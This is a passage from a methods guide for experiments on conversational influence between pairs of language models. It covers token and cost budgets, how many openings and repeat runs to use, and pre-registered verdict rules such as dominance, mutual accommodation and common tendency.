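| Model swap | 3 pairs × 2 directions × 2 moments × 10 openings × 5 runs | 600 | 24,000 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 108,000 |

A fixed-partner conversation needs only 20 calls because the other half of the conversation already exists. The swaps reuse the self-play histories, so the table includes only the 40 new messages.

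Most of the expense comes from rereading, since the program sends the whole history with every call. With messages of 200 tokens, the models write 8,000 tokens per conversation but read 156,000. Across the mixed-play and self-play parts, they write about 14 million tokens and read about 281 million. At hypothetical prices of $5 per million tokens written and $1 per million read, those parts would cost about $350. Having a judge score every message would add 72,000 calls.

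Ten openings may be too few. Ko and Geiping's dominance scores, from 20 topics each, have a typical margin of error of 0.12. If all the variation came from chance differences between runs, 100 conversations per pair would reduce the margin to about 0.05. But if all the variation came from differences between topics, the margin with ten openings would be about 0.17, however many times the researcher repeated each one. Running 25 openings twice takes as many conversations as running ten openings five times, and would keep the margin near 0.11 even in that case. Two runs per opening are also enough to separate pair-specific effects from noise and to correct the pull score.

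### Decision rules

The researcher should write down the rules before seeing any results. With 15 pairs and 20 traits, there are 300 possible comparisons, and about 15 would pass a 95 per cent test by chance alone. The researcher should therefore choose one main measure in advance, such as dominance in embedding space, and treat the rest as exploratory. The researcher should also set the smallest lead worth reporting, which is 0.10 in this example.

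Before looking for a leader, the researcher checks that the conversations have settled and that neither model has changed during the experiment. Each pair then gets one of these verdicts:

| Verdict | What the results must show |
|---|---|
| Dominance by A | The whole 95% interval for A's dominance is above 0.10, and A leads in both speaking orders |
| Mutual accommodation | The whole interval for dominance is between −0.10 and 0.10, and both pulls are clearly above 0.10 |
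| Little influence | Both pulls are clearly between −0.10 and 0.10 |
| Common tendency | Both models reach the same state in self-play and together, and each still reaches it with a fixed partner that doesn't show it |
| Cannot tell | Anything else |

The first three verdicts apply only if the two models' self-play conversations end in clearly different states. The rule for a common tendency uses a fixed partner to exclude states that appear only when two models amplify each other.

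Mutual accommodation needs its own evidence, because failing to find a leader doesn't prove that two models are equal. Sadab and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared appeals for one person with appeals for a group. The amounts raised didn't differ significantly, but a small experiment could have missed a real difference. So they also tested for a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations and ruled it out.

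The interval rule for dominance would accept 11 of Ko and Geiping's 17 results. The other six, including Claude Haiku's small lead over Qwen, would count as "cannot tell" because none has an interval narrow enough to show that the models are level.
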